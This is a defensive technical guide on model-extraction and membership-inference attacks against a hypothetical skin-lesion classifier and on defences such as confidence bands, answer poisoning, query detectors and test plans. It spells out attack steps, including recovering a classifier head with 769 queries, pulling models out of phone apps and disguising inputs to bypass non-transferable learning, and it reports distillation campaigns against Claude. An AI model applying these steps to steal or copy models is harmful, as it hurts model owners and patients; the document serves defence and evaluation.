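The benefit of hiding the scores varies greatly between models. Tang, Dai and colleagues, in *ModelGuard*, attacked four classifiers with 50,000 unrelated photographs each. Hiding the scores lowered the accuracy of the best copy by 18 points for a classifier of 200 bird species, but by less than 2 points for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They attribute the small effect on CIFAR-10 to its having only ten classes. If so, hiding the scores would also help little for a classifier with eight. However, the number of classes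 can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was only 7 points for a classifier of 256 kinds of object. ImageNet, which supplied the queries for both large classifiers, contains many everyday objects but few of the 200 bird species, and it covers skin lesions poorly too.

Doctors would lose useful information, because a melanoma diagnosis with a confidence of 0.71 is different from one at 0.45. The company could instead return the diagnosis with one of three confidence bands, which allows at most 24 different answers, or less than 5 bits per query. The company should then repeat the extraction test on exactly this format, since an attacker can still train a substitute on the bands.

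### Misleading answers for unsuitable images

The lesion classifier accepts any image file, so a stranger with a stolen password could query it with photographs of buses. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, called adaptive misinformation, gives such a person false answers. It works in three steps:

1. Train the real model on its own task and also on a collection of unrelated images. For the unrelated images, training pushes the model towards giving every class the same probability.
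2. Train a second network on the task images to give wrong answers.
3. For each query, check how confident the real model is. If its highest probability is above a threshold, return its answer. Otherwise, return the wrong answer from the second network.

In practice the defence blends the two answers. If $f(x)$ and $\hat f(x)$ are the probabilities from the real and the misleading network, the user receives

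$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\nu\,(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

where $y_{\max}$ is the real model's highest probability and $\tau$ is the threshold. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, which makes the blend almost a switch. With a threshold of 0.5, a lesion scored at 0.71 gets the true answer, and a bus scored at 0.30 gets a false one.

Their best-known result is for a classifier of 17 kinds of flower. An attacker with 50,000 ImageNet photographs built a copy that was 14.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defence that altered every answer. But both defences reduced the classifier's accuracy for honest users from 98.2% to about 91%. At milder settings, the loss was less than half a percentage point.

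The first step, training the model to be unsure about unrelated images, provides part of the protection even before the defence returns any false answers. In a test on pictures of clothing, a copy of a model trained this way reached 39.47% accuracy, compared with 65.87% for a copy of an ordinary model.

An attacker who knows about the defence can get around much of it. Kariyappa and Qureshi discuss an attacker who keeps only the confident answers, and suggest adjusting the false answers to look equally confident. Tang and colleagues tested a stronger adaptive attack, in which the attacker builds a table pairing original answers with the altered answers the defence would return, then uses it to estimate the original of each answer received. On the bird classifier, the defence cut the accuracy of a simple copy from 71.3% to 52.1%. Using the table raised accuracy to 71.6%, so the defence no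 longer gave any protection.

The defence has two further problems for the lesion company. First, it relies on attackers lacking suitable images, but clinics have plenty. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attacks with images from the target's own domain as the most straightforward kind. Second, it is unsafe because it would mislead the patients with the most ambiguous lesions. For example, the model might give an unusual melanoma a score of 0.45 for melanoma and 0.40 for an ordinary mole, and the service would then deliberately return a wrong diagnosis.

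A medical service should refuse such images instead. The company could train its model to report low confidence on pictures that don't show skin, reject those pictures openly, and mark uncertain lesions for a doctor to review. This would discourage an outsider who sends unrelated photographs, without giving anyone a false diagnosis.

### Models that fail outside their domain

Non-transferable learning builds the restriction into the model's weights. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) aimed to train a model that works on images from an authorised domain but fails on images from other domains, even when they show the same classes. The lesion company might authorise only images from a particular skin camera, so that the model would fail on phone photographs.

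In simplified notation, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{in}} - \min(\beta,\ \lambda\, L_{\text{out}}\, D)$$

Here $L_{\text{in}}$ is the loss on authorised images and $L_{\text{out}}$ is the loss on unauthorised ones. Because the formula subtracts $L_{\text{out}}$, training makes the model worse on unauthorised images. $D$ measures the distance between the network's features for the two groups, which training also increases. The cap $\beta$ prevents training from reducing accuracy on authorised images to further increase the error on unauthorised ones. If the developer has no examples of unauthorised images, a generator produces variations on the authorised ones at several distances from the originals.

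In one test, an ordinary network trained on digits with varied backgrounds also recognised plain handwritten digits with 97.0% accuracy. After non-transferable learning, its accuracy on the plain digits was 11.7%, close to guessing. When the training used generated variations instead of real examples, it was 14.7%. Accuracy on the authorised digits, those with varied backgrounds, fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

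Wang and colleagues also trained models to work only on images that carry a faint patch. A handwritten-digit classifier was 98.5% accurate with the patch and 11.6% accurate without it. The lesion company could have the clinics' software add such a patch to every photograph. But the patch works like a shared password, and anyone who had the same photograph with and without it could work out the patch by comparing the two. Wang and colleagues left the problem of forgery for later work.

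These experiments measured how well people can use the model. One can infer that an outsider who trains a substitute on near-random answers should get a poor copy, but the experiments did not test copying.

The method has also been less successful on harder data. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) compared five versions of it on nine image datasets. On average, the five versions lost between 4 and 13 points of accuracy in the authorised domain. The original version hardly worked on pictures of office and household objects, where it lowered unauthorised accuracy only from 36.9% to 32.4%. On another large dataset, it cut authorised accuracy from 45.6% to 7.6%.

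An attacker who has the weights can remove the restriction. Hong and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the authorised training images and tried five ways of retraining the model. Most had little effect, but TransNTL, an attack designed for this purpose, worked on all five versions. It raised accuracy on unauthorised images to between 44% and 64%, compared with 66% for an ordinary model. TransNTL trains the model to give the same answers to slightly altered authorised images as to the originals, which restores its ability to generalise.

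Keeping the weights secret doesn't solve the problem, as Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, showed. Their attacker sees only the model's scores and has 1% of the authorised training images. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes the pictures:

1. A disguising network alters each unauthorised image until another network can't distinguish it from an authorised one.
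2. A reverse network has to restore the original from the disguised image, so the disguise can't destroy the content.
3. The attacker compares the model's answers to disguised and authorised images, and adjusts the disguise until the model is about equally confident on both and spreads its answers over the classes in similar proportions.

On one pair of domains, this raised unauthorised accuracy from 9.8% to 61.4%. On a pair that differed more, it rose only from 6.7% to 21.7%. Skipping the third step barely weakened the attack on the first pair, where accuracy still reached 59.6%, so a query limit would do little to stop anyone from learning the disguise.

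The attack needs authorised images, which the lesion company's clinics have. A clinic could therefore help a phone-app developer disguise phone photographs as images from the approved camera. But the phone photographs and the authorised images must show the same classes, so disguising photographs of unrelated objects, such as buses, wouldn't produce useful images of moles.

### Fewer classes or tasks

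Narrowing the task limits what an attacker can gain by copying the model, since a copied lesion classifier can only classify lesions. But a model with a simpler task may also be easier to copy, as comparisons between classifiers with 10, 100 and 200 classes suggest.

Removing classes doesn't help against an attacker who solves for the head, because the attack takes 769 suitable queries whether the model has 80 classes, 8 or 2.

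Fewer classes can make membership inference harder, provided the company doesn't also discard photographs. But if it merged the eight lesion types into "benign" and "malignant", doctors would lose the specific diagnosis, which may be what they pay for. If they need that diagnosis to choose a treatment, merging the types isn't worth considering.

### On a server or inside an app

The company can enforce all the restrictions above if it runs the model on its own server. If it puts the model in a phone app, anyone who extracts the model can run unlimited queries offline, read every score and remove the input filter.

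Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks on models that run on phones and other devices. They describe how an attacker might steal a health app's model for diagnosing skin cancer and other conditions:

1. Download the app, unpack it and look for the model file.
2. If the developer has encrypted the file, run the app and copy the model from memory, where it has to be decrypted before use.
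3. If the model runs in a protected part of the processor, observe the data that passes between that part and the rest of the phone.
4. If that fails too, send queries and train a substitute.

Few attackers have needed to go beyond the first step. In a 2019 study that Nayan and colleagues cite, researchers downloaded 16,500 apps and extracted 211 models. Developers had obfuscated 39.2% of them and encrypted 19.2%. In a later study of three app stores, between 34% and 76% of the models had no protection, depending on the store. More than 80 apps used the same model, so stealing one model can expose many products. Stronger protections exist, but Nayan and colleagues found that much of the research code for them was unavailable or didn't work as published, and that some methods used a lot of computation and battery power.

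Large companies face the same problem. In August 2021, a developer extracted NeuralHash from Apple's operating-system software. Apple had announced that it would use this network, which turns each photograph into a short code, or hash, to recognise known child-abuse images. Others soon used the extracted network to create unrelated pictures with identical hashes. Apple said the extracted version wasn't final, and that its design included a second check on its servers with a different, secret hash, meant to catch pictures designed to fool the public one.

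Server deployment has drawbacks for users because it requires a connection and patients' photographs have to leave the phone. A developer might try to keep the photographs on the phone by running the public backbone there and only the head on the server. The phone would then send 768 features instead of a photograph.

For the lesion classifier, this would make the head even easier to steal. An attacker could send invented features instead of ones computed from a photograph. Setting all 768 to zero reveals the constants, and setting one feature to 1 and the rest to zero reveals the weights for that feature. The attack still takes 769 queries, but image processing and near-identical equations no longer complicate it. Features can also reveal what a photograph shows, so the patients would gain less privacy than it seems.

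### Private parts

An attacker who can't download the target's backbone has to use a different one, which made copies much less faithful in the experiment by Fu and colleagues. A private backbone also prevents the attacker from solving for the head exactly.

The company could license a backbone that isn't public, if it can find one that is accurate enough, or fine-tune its present one. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but it usually made trained copies more faithful in earlier experiments, and it leaves the model more room to memorise individual photographs. The company would therefore need to repeat its membership tests after fine-tuning and consider also testing for reconstruction.

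The architecture can be worth hiding too. Luan, Wang and colleagues argue that most defences protect a model's behaviour but not its architecture. Their defence, Dynamic Neural Fortresses, makes queries that look like attacks exit the network at a randomly chosen early layer and returns a misleading answer. A clinic's photographs are unlikely to look like an attack, and the lesion company's architecture is already public.

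### Comparing the restrictions

The table shows how each of the seven restrictions affects an attacker's ability to get each of the four things they may want. "Measured" means an experiment tested the effect or recorded what the attack needed. "Argued" means the effect follows from how the attack works. "Unknown" means the evidence above is not enough to determine the effect.

| Restriction | Copying the model | Recovering weights or architecture | Identifying training images | Reconstructing images |
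|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer users | Fewer attackers (argued) | Fewer attackers (argued) | Fewer attackers (argued) | Fewer attackers (argued) |
| Fewer queries | Helps (measured) | Helps, but not for a head on a public backbone (measured) | Little effect (measured) | Helps if the weights are secret (measured) |
| Less detailed answers | Helps, mainly against outsiders (measured) | Helps (measured) | Probably helps (argued) | Little effect (measured) |
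| Fewer kinds of image | Helps against unprepared outsiders (measured) | Helps against outsiders (argued) | No effect, since training images are allowed (argued) | Unknown |
| Fewer classes | May make it easier (measured roughly) | Hides the backbone's width, but not the head (argued) | Helps if no photographs are lost (measured) | Unknown |
| Weights on a server | Prevents theft from the app (measured) | Prevents theft from the app (measured) | Little effect (argued) | Helps (measured) |
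| Private backbone | Helps (measured for one backbone) | Prevents exact recovery of the head (measured on text) | May hurt if trained on private images (argued) | May hurt if trained on private images (argued) |

The measured cells come from experiments that changed a technical setting, such as the number of queries or the detail of the answers. None of them compared what attackers obtained from the same model behind a public website and behind a private login, with everything else kept the same. The row for fewer users therefore contains only arguments, even though people usually mean this restriction when they talk about a narrow deployment.

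The benefit of each restriction also depends on which others are in place. Hiding the scores and refusing unrelated images both work mainly against outsiders, so a company that already does one may gain little from the other. Keeping the weights on a server, by contrast, makes most of the other restrictions possible.

### What the lesion company should change

Restricting inputs gives the company little protection against the clinics, because they already have the right images. The most urgent weakness is that the model returns full probabilities and uses an unchanged public backbone, which together let any clinic recover the head in about two weeks. The company should replace the probabilities with a diagnosis and a confidence band. This change takes an afternoon and leaves doctors with most of the information they use.

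A clinic could still train a head on the bands, but it would probably need more photographs, and the result would be less exact. If the company's tests still produce a very faithful copy after a few thousand queries, it should look for a private backbone.

The operator should keep the model on its server, refuse pictures that don't show skin, and set each clinic's daily limit slightly above its busiest normal day. These measures barely inconvenience honest users. They would stop data-free attacks and make a stolen password less useful to someone without lesion photographs.

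Most of these changes won't stop an insurer who holds a patient's photograph and can submit one query through a clinic. To protect that patient, the company has to change how it trains the model, for example by reducing overfitting or using differential privacy.

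## Choosing defences that act on queries and answers

Restricting the deployment doesn't stop a clinic with a legitimate account from collecting answers, because the clinic can send suitable photographs at a normal rate. The lesion company could also alter its answers so that they make poor training material, or watch the queries for signs of an attack. Both defences make the service worse for honest users, because altered answers are less accurate and a detector sometimes blocks the wrong person.

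### Altering answers to spoil a copy

The simplest way to alter a model's answers is to round its probabilities. When Tang and colleagues rounded a bird classifier's probabilities to one decimal place, the best copy was still 66.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% without rounding.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, looked for the alteration that most disrupts a substitute's training. Let $G$ be a matrix with one row per class, where each row is the change in the substitute's weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of that class. If the service returns the probabilities $y$, training moves the weights in the direction $G^\top y$. The service therefore searches for altered probabilities $\tilde y$ that turn this direction as far as possible from the true one:

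$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \big[1-\cos\angle(G^\top\tilde y,\ G^\top y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k |\tilde y_k - y_k| \le \varepsilon$$

The sum is the distortion, which is at most 2, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit the company sets on it. The service cannot access the attacker's substitute, so it computes $G$ on a stand-in network with random weights. It tries each answer that gives a single class a probability of 1, picks the one that turns the direction most, and blends it with the true answer until the distortion reaches the limit.

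One defence is for the service to alter each answer separately. When an attacker copied a bird classifier using 50,000 queries with unrelated photographs, this defence cut the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9%, while the original classifier lost 2 points. Attackers gain nothing by spreading their queries over several accounts, because the alteration to each answer doesn't depend on other queries.

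If the service never changes the top label, an attacker can ignore the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on the top labels alone recovered most of the accuracy that the defence had taken away. When the service could also change labels, the copy stayed 9 points less accurate, but honest users got some wrong answers.

The permitted distortion can also be large. With a limit of 1.0, a service may move half of the total probability between classes. For the photograph with 0.71 for melanoma and 0.19 for an ordinary mole, the service could return 0.21 for melanoma, 0.19 for a mole and 0.10 for each of the other six classes. Melanoma would still be the top label, but the doctor would think the model was almost guessing.

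Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, developed a more efficient method called gradient redirection. It pushes every update towards one fixed direction $z$, so that small pushes from many queries add up instead of cancelling out. The service maximises $\tilde y \cdot (Gz)$, where each class's fixed value is its entry in $Gz$. The best solution is to add $\varepsilon/2$ to the probability of the class with the highest value and take the same amount from the classes with the lowest values. With a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, the service might raise the mole's probability from 0.19 to 0.29.

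When Mazeika and colleagues allowed a CIFAR-10 classifier to lose one point of accuracy, their defence raised the copy's error rate from 9.0% to 16.4%, while prediction poisoning raised it to 12.6%. The table shows the copy's error rate when they limited the average distortion instead. The attacker's images resembled the target's training images.

| Target's task | No defence | Distortion 0.1 | Distortion 0.2 | Distortion 0.5 |
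|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5% | 36.5% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| 200 bird species | 40.3% | 41.8% | 44.6% | 55.6% |

Small distortions hardly affected the copies. A distortion of 0.5 did affect them, but it could also change a melanoma score from 0.71 to 0.46. The experiment also favours the defence, because Mazeika and colleagues trained the stand-in network on the attacker's own queries, which a real service would first have to separate from other users' queries.

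### Recovering the original answers

An attacker who knows how a service alters its answers can try to reverse the alteration. In *D-DAE*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do this. The attacker builds small models, applies the defence to those models' answers, and trains the network to turn the altered answers back into the originals. The attack also includes a detector for unknown defences, so a company can't rely on keeping its defence secret.

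Tang and colleagues designed a defence called ModelGuard with such attackers in mind. They made two versions, and both preserve the top label. ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker trains on the answers as returned. It moves probability to the classes with the lowest true probabilities, as far as the distortion limit allows. ModelGuard-S assumes that the attacker will try to recover the originals, and works as follows:

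1. Keep a list of reference answers for each top label.
2. When the model computes a new answer, go through the list for its top label and return the first reference answer within the distortion limit.
3. If there is none, add the new answer to the end of the list and return it unchanged.

Many true answers lead to the same reference answer, so the attacker can't tell which one the model computed. Returning the first match instead of the closest one keeps the answers consistent. When Tang and colleagues tried returning the closest match, 2,443 of 50,000 answers from the bird classifier changed when they sent the same images again. Averaging the two answers gave a better estimate of the true answer.

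The table shows the accuracy of copies of the bird classifier. The distortion limit was 1.0, except for the top-label defence, which has no limit. The table attack looks up which original answers could have produced the altered one and averages them. The last column gives the best result from any attack tested, including some not shown.

| Defence | Trained on answers as returned | D-DAE | Table attack | Best attack |
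|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 63.3% | 46.1% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Prediction poisoning | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 45.5% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Top label only | 49.1% | 48.9% | 33.8% | 53.3% |

ModelGuard-W looks strongest in the first column and loses almost all its effect in the last. Against prediction poisoning, D-DAE recovered about half of the lost accuracy and the table attack nearly all of it. However, to keep the table small, Tang and colleagues filled it with answers close to each query's true answer, which a real attacker wouldn't know. The same caveat applies to their attack on adaptive misinformation, the defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi that gives false answers to unsuitable images. The table attack is therefore best read as a worst case, and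 D-DAE as a more realistic one.

Only ModelGuard-S and label-only answers held up against every attack. ModelGuard-S gives honest users more information with about the same protection. With a distortion limit of 0.75, users could still use its top probability to tell suitable from unsuitable images fairly well, which they can't do with a label alone.

On CIFAR-10, every defence lowered the best copy's accuracy only slightly, from 87.9% to between 85.4% and 87.4%. The lesion classifier has even fewer classes, so these defences may not protect it much either.

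Like ModelGuard-S, the lesion company's confidence bands would give the same answer for many different scores. A band always contains the model's actual score for the photograph, whereas ModelGuard-S often returns probabilities that belong to another patient's photograph. A service that returns only bands can't also poison its probabilities, because it doesn't return any.

### Answers that vary at random

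A service can also make its answers unpredictable. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) studied networks that do this as a side effect. Units in a spiking network exchange brief pulses instead of numbers. With random encoding, a common way to feed in an image, each pixel sends a pulse at each of ten time steps with a probability equal to its brightness. The same image can get different labels because the pulses differ every time.

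Moshruba and Parsa attacked spiking and ordinary networks with up to 102,400 queries each, using only top labels. On ordinary test images, copies of the spiking networks were usually about as faithful as copies of the ordinary ones. On random pixels, the fidelity of the spiking networks' copies was 38% lower on average. A copy can't consistently match a target that gives different answers to the same input, and after adjusting for how often the target repeated its own answer, the difference shrank to 8%.

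The randomness did hinder attackers who wanted adversarial images. In the strongest attack on a handwritten-digit classifier, 50.3% of the images made using a copy of the target made an ordinary target give the wrong answer the attacker chose, compared with 15.4% for a spiking target.

An attacker can remove much of this protection by sending each image five times and keeping the most common label. Moshruba and Parsa tried this with a weaker attack by Papernot and colleagues. The success rate against the spiking target rose from 1.9% to 12.0%, slightly above the 11.4% for the ordinary target. The copy's fidelity on test images stayed at about 90%, compared with 96% for a copy of the ordinary target, but this gap didn't appear on the other two datasets.

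For the lesion company, the harm from random answers would outweigh the protection. On CIFAR-10, the spiking network was nearly 8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one, and it gave its most common label only 81% of the time when given the same image repeatedly. A lesion classifier that varied this much might give a doctor two different diagnoses for the same photograph.

### Watching for unusual queries

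Detection leaves the answers alone and looks for users whose queries differ from normal ones. *PRADA* (2018) does this with the distances between a user's images. Distances between natural images tend to follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes new images by slightly altering old ones produces many unusually short distances, which distort the curve. To measure this, PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk test:

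$$W = \frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\, d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in increasing order, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ are calculated from a bell curve. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they depart too far from it.

*FDINet* (2023) computes an index of how far the target model's internal activations for a query deviate from those for images in the model's domain, and uses the index to find users who may be working together.

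Both methods need enough queries from each user. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, proposed a detector that judges each image separately and ignores who sent it. They trained a flow model, a network that gradually transforms random noise into realistic images. Running it backwards turns an image $x$ into noise $z_0$ and gives the image's likelihood:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \text{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}(z_t,t)\right)dt$$

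The first term measures how typical the resulting noise is, and the second corrects for how much the transformation $f$ stretches or compresses the space of images. The service blocks any image whose likelihood falls below a threshold, which the company sets using legitimate images.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested all three detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 200 attack queries and 200 ordinary images. The attack queries came from MAZE and DisGUIDE, which both generate their own images.

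| Detector | Attack | Detected, one account | Detected, 100 accounts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | MAZE | 84.0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | DisGUIDE | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| FDINet | MAZE | 54.5% | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| FDINet | DisGUIDE | 100% | 100% | 53.0% |
| FlowGuard | MAZE | 96.5% | 96.5% | 17.0% |
| FlowGuard | DisGUIDE | 100% | 100% | 17.0% |

PRADA's drop to zero is less significant than it looks, because spreading 200 queries over 100 accounts leaves only two per account, too few to judge the shape of a distribution. A data-free attack with 8 million queries would leave 80,000 per account, which might be enough for PRADA to detect it. FDINet flagged ordinary images about as often as MAZE's queries, so it did no better than chance against MAZE.

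FlowGuard's false-alarm rate would make it hard to use. If the 40 clinics each uploaded 50 photographs a day, a 17% rate would block 340 legitimate photographs daily. Even if one photograph in a thousand came from an attacker, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be caused by attacks. The company could lower the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more attacks.

The test also covered only invented images, one dataset and a single run. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the detector could generate images to which the flow model assigns a higher likelihood. An attacker with real lesion photographs would also get past the detector, since the flow model is trained to accept such images. The lesion company has little need for the detector because an ordinary query limit already stops attacks that take millions of queries.

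Watching for near-duplicates could be more useful. Some label-only attacks query the model with many slightly altered versions of one image to infer membership or reconstruct a face. A clinic might resubmit a photograph once or twice, but it has no obvious reason to send thirty shifted copies. An attacker could spread the copies over several accounts, so the company should compare photographs across all clinics.

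### Making each query cost computation

A company can also slow down suspicious users instead of blocking them. In calibrated proof of work, which Adam Dziedzic and colleagues proposed in 2022, a user's computer has to solve a puzzle before the user can read an answer. The puzzle takes much more computation to solve than to check, and it gets harder as the user's queries reveal more about the model.

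If every puzzle took ten seconds, a clinic would need about eight minutes of computer time to submit 50 photographs. A data-free attack with 20 million queries would take one computer more than six years, though a thousand computers could finish in under three days. The puzzles would add only two hours to the 16-day attack that solves for the lesion classifier's head. To slow that attack much, they would have to be far harder for the attacking clinic than for others, but its queries are ordinary photographs. Tang and colleagues add that attackers can avoid this kind of defence by dividing their queries among several users, so that no single user appears to learn much.

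### A theoretical limit on detection

Research in cryptography suggests that better detectors can't always solve the problem. In covert learning, introduced by Ran Canetti and Ari Karchmer in 2021, an attacker constructs queries that look random to any observer but contain a hidden pattern. Only the attacker has the key to the pattern, and uses it to extract information from the answers.

A 2023 theorem applies this idea to every defence that looks for attackers by analysing the distribution of their queries. Such a defence is complete if honest users can work freely, and sound if it prevents attackers from extracting the model. The theorem shows that no efficient defence of this type can be both complete and sound for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is very hard. This well-known problem is to find a secret string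 of bits from many sums of those bits when some of the sums are wrong.

The theorem doesn't prove that anyone can covertly copy an image classifier, because the known covert attacks work on much simpler models, with inputs whose parts vary independently, like a series of coin tosses. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a covert query built this way would look like noise and stand out among photographs of skin. The theorem also doesn't cover defences such as checking who owns an account, altering answers or charging for queries.

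If the service returns full probabilities, a clinic can solve for the lesion classifier's head using 769 photographs from its normal work. The clinic doesn't need cryptography to hide this attack. No detector could distinguish its queries from honest ones, because an honest clinic would send the same photographs.

### Evidence from the 2026 distillation campaigns

Most evidence from real services concerns general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation here means training a model on another model's answers. The campaigns mainly targeted reasoning, coding and use of software tools. One also targeted computer vision, but none attacked a specialised image classifier.

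These figures give an average of about 670 exchanges per account. A clinic uploads that many photographs in two weeks, so a per-account limit would have to be very strict to stop such a campaign. Anthropic found the campaigns partly by comparing accounts. It saw variations of the same request coming from hundreds of accounts, and in one campaign it also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges, was still running when Anthropic detected it. These are the company's own findings about its competitors, and they can't show how many campaigns it missed.

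In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory about distillation by six Chinese companies. The targets it lists include models that generate images. It advises AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share information with other providers, and to subtly alter their answers to suspected attackers. A medical service shouldn't alter its answers, because if it suspects a legitimate user by mistake, a patient could get a false diagnosis.

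*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit attackers with many accounts without having to detect them. It applies to models that generate text or images, which normally give a different answer each time. The service links the random choices behind its answers, so that similar requests from different accounts tend to produce similar results, while the answers to each account still vary normally. In the simplest version, an attacker with $K$ accounts and $T$ queries from each learns no more than from a single account with $T$ queries. The usual bound on the copy's error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large as it would be without the defence. The method would not help the lesion company, because its classifier already gives every clinic the same answer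 to the same photograph.

### What a small group of known users adds

A narrow deployment should make detection easier, though this is an argument and not a measured result. FlowGuard was tested on a public image collection, and Anthropic's evidence comes from a service with very many users. Neither source compared detection on open and private services.

The first advantage is that the lesion company knows its users. If it opens accounts only for clinics under contract, nobody can easily create thousands of accounts. It can also phone a clinic after an alarm instead of blocking a doctor, so it can tolerate more false alarms than a service with millions of strangers. One alarm per clinic each month would mean 40 calls, which one employee could handle.

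The second advantage is a stable baseline. Each clinic probably uses the same few cameras, uploads a similar number of photographs every week and sees a similar mix of diagnoses. The company can compare a clinic's current use with its past use, so a sudden batch of images from an unfamiliar camera, a doubling of uploads or a run of near-duplicates would stand out. Some of these changes will have innocent causes, such as a new camera or another doctor joining the practice.

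A baseline helps most against an outsider with a stolen password, who doesn't know how the clinic normally behaves and may have no suitable photographs. It helps much less against the clinic itself, because an employee can save the answers to the clinic's daily uploads without changing its queries.

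## Testing the protected model and recognising a stolen copy

Monitoring can miss a thief inside a clinic, so the lesion company has to find out in advance how useful its model's answers would be to a thief. It also needs a way to tell whether a suspiciously similar rival product uses a copy of its model.

### What to fix before the test

A company can make almost any defence look good by testing it against a weak attacker. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that few of their results are comparable. It sorted the attacks by the images the attacker had, the answers the target model returned, and whether the copy had the same architecture as the target. A quarter of the 24 possible combinations appeared in none of the papers. Only 7 papers stated whether the target was pretrained, although pretraining can change the results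 a lot.

The paper recommends settling and reporting these points:

- the attacker's images, and any overlap with the target's training or test images
- what the service returns
- the architecture and pretraining of both models
- the query budget, including queries that the attacker spends on checking the copy
- a baseline attack that relies on the same assumptions

It also recommends reporting the copy's accuracy and fidelity alongside the target's own accuracy. A third measure, transferability, is the share of adversarial images made using the copy that also fool the target. Transferability figures are hard to compare because 12 papers set maximum pixel changes ranging from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger changes fool models more easily.

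### Letting the attacker respond to the defence

The test attacker should know how the defence works and adapt to it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* shows this with HAMP, a defence that replaces a model's probabilities with random ones in the same order. Against HAMP, the standard likelihood-ratio attack identified only 2.1% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker who knows the probabilities are random can use a label-only attack instead, which identified nearly three times as many.

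A test can also stop too early to show whether a defence lasts. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) studied defences that try to stop rivals from training on a language model's answers. One of them alters the answers so that a copy trained on them performs worse. It seemed to work immediately after this training, but they then trained the copy further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions to problems. At the two weaker settings of the defence, the copy almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. Those settings cut the protected model's performance by 10% and 30%. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the copy, but it cut the protected model's performance by 86%.

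Javaheri and colleagues did their further training only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, and only with mathematics, so their results don't show that image classifiers behave the same way. But a thief with a poor copy of the lesion classifier could similarly improve it by training it further on a few hundred photographs with confirmed diagnoses. The lesion company should include this further training in its test and compare the resulting model with one trained on those photographs alone.

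### Scoring privacy on the most exposed photographs

An average can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* illustrates this with a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals whether one particular record is in the training set and nothing about any other record. If $|D|$ is the number of records tested, then

$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

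With 50,000 records, the true positive rate is at most 0.002 percentage points above the false positive rate, so the defence would pass a standard test.

Real models have the same problem to a lesser degree. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was about 4% over all images, but 99.9% for the most exposed one. Measuring this took 20,000 trained models. Another method needs fewer models because it uses canaries, which are images chosen to be as exposed as the most exposed real ones. The tester adds each canary to the training data in a random half of the runs and attacks only the canaries. Mislabelled images work well for ordinary classifiers, because a model rarely gives the wrong label unless it has memorised it. With 500 mislabelled canaries, 64 models were enough to approximate the result for the most exposed image.

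The best canaries depend on the defence. SELENA, for example, trains several models on different parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate, for each image, only the models that didn't train on it. The attack identified 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, but 52.7% when each could have a correctly labelled duplicate in the training set, because information leaked through the duplicate. The lesion company may have several photographs of the same lesion, so its canaries should include such pairs.

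Training with the noise used for differential privacy outperformed all five defences in the study, even with too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee. At similar accuracy, attacks on models with the other defences had a TPR at least 5.5 times as high. Noisy training is therefore a useful baseline for any other privacy defence the company considers.

### A test plan for the lesion classifier

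Suppose the company now returns a diagnosis with a confidence band, refuses pictures that don't show skin, and allows each clinic 100 queries a day. It could then run five tests:

| Attack | Budget | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic copies the model | 10,000 new lesion photographs | Fidelity at most 5 points above a model trained on the same photographs with doctors' diagnoses |
| An outsider with a stolen password copies it | 3,000 public or synthetic images, or 30 days of queries | Fidelity at most 5 points above the same substitute before any queries |
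| Someone makes adversarial images on the best copy | No further queries, and changes too small to notice | Success rate at most 5 points above images made on a model built without queries |
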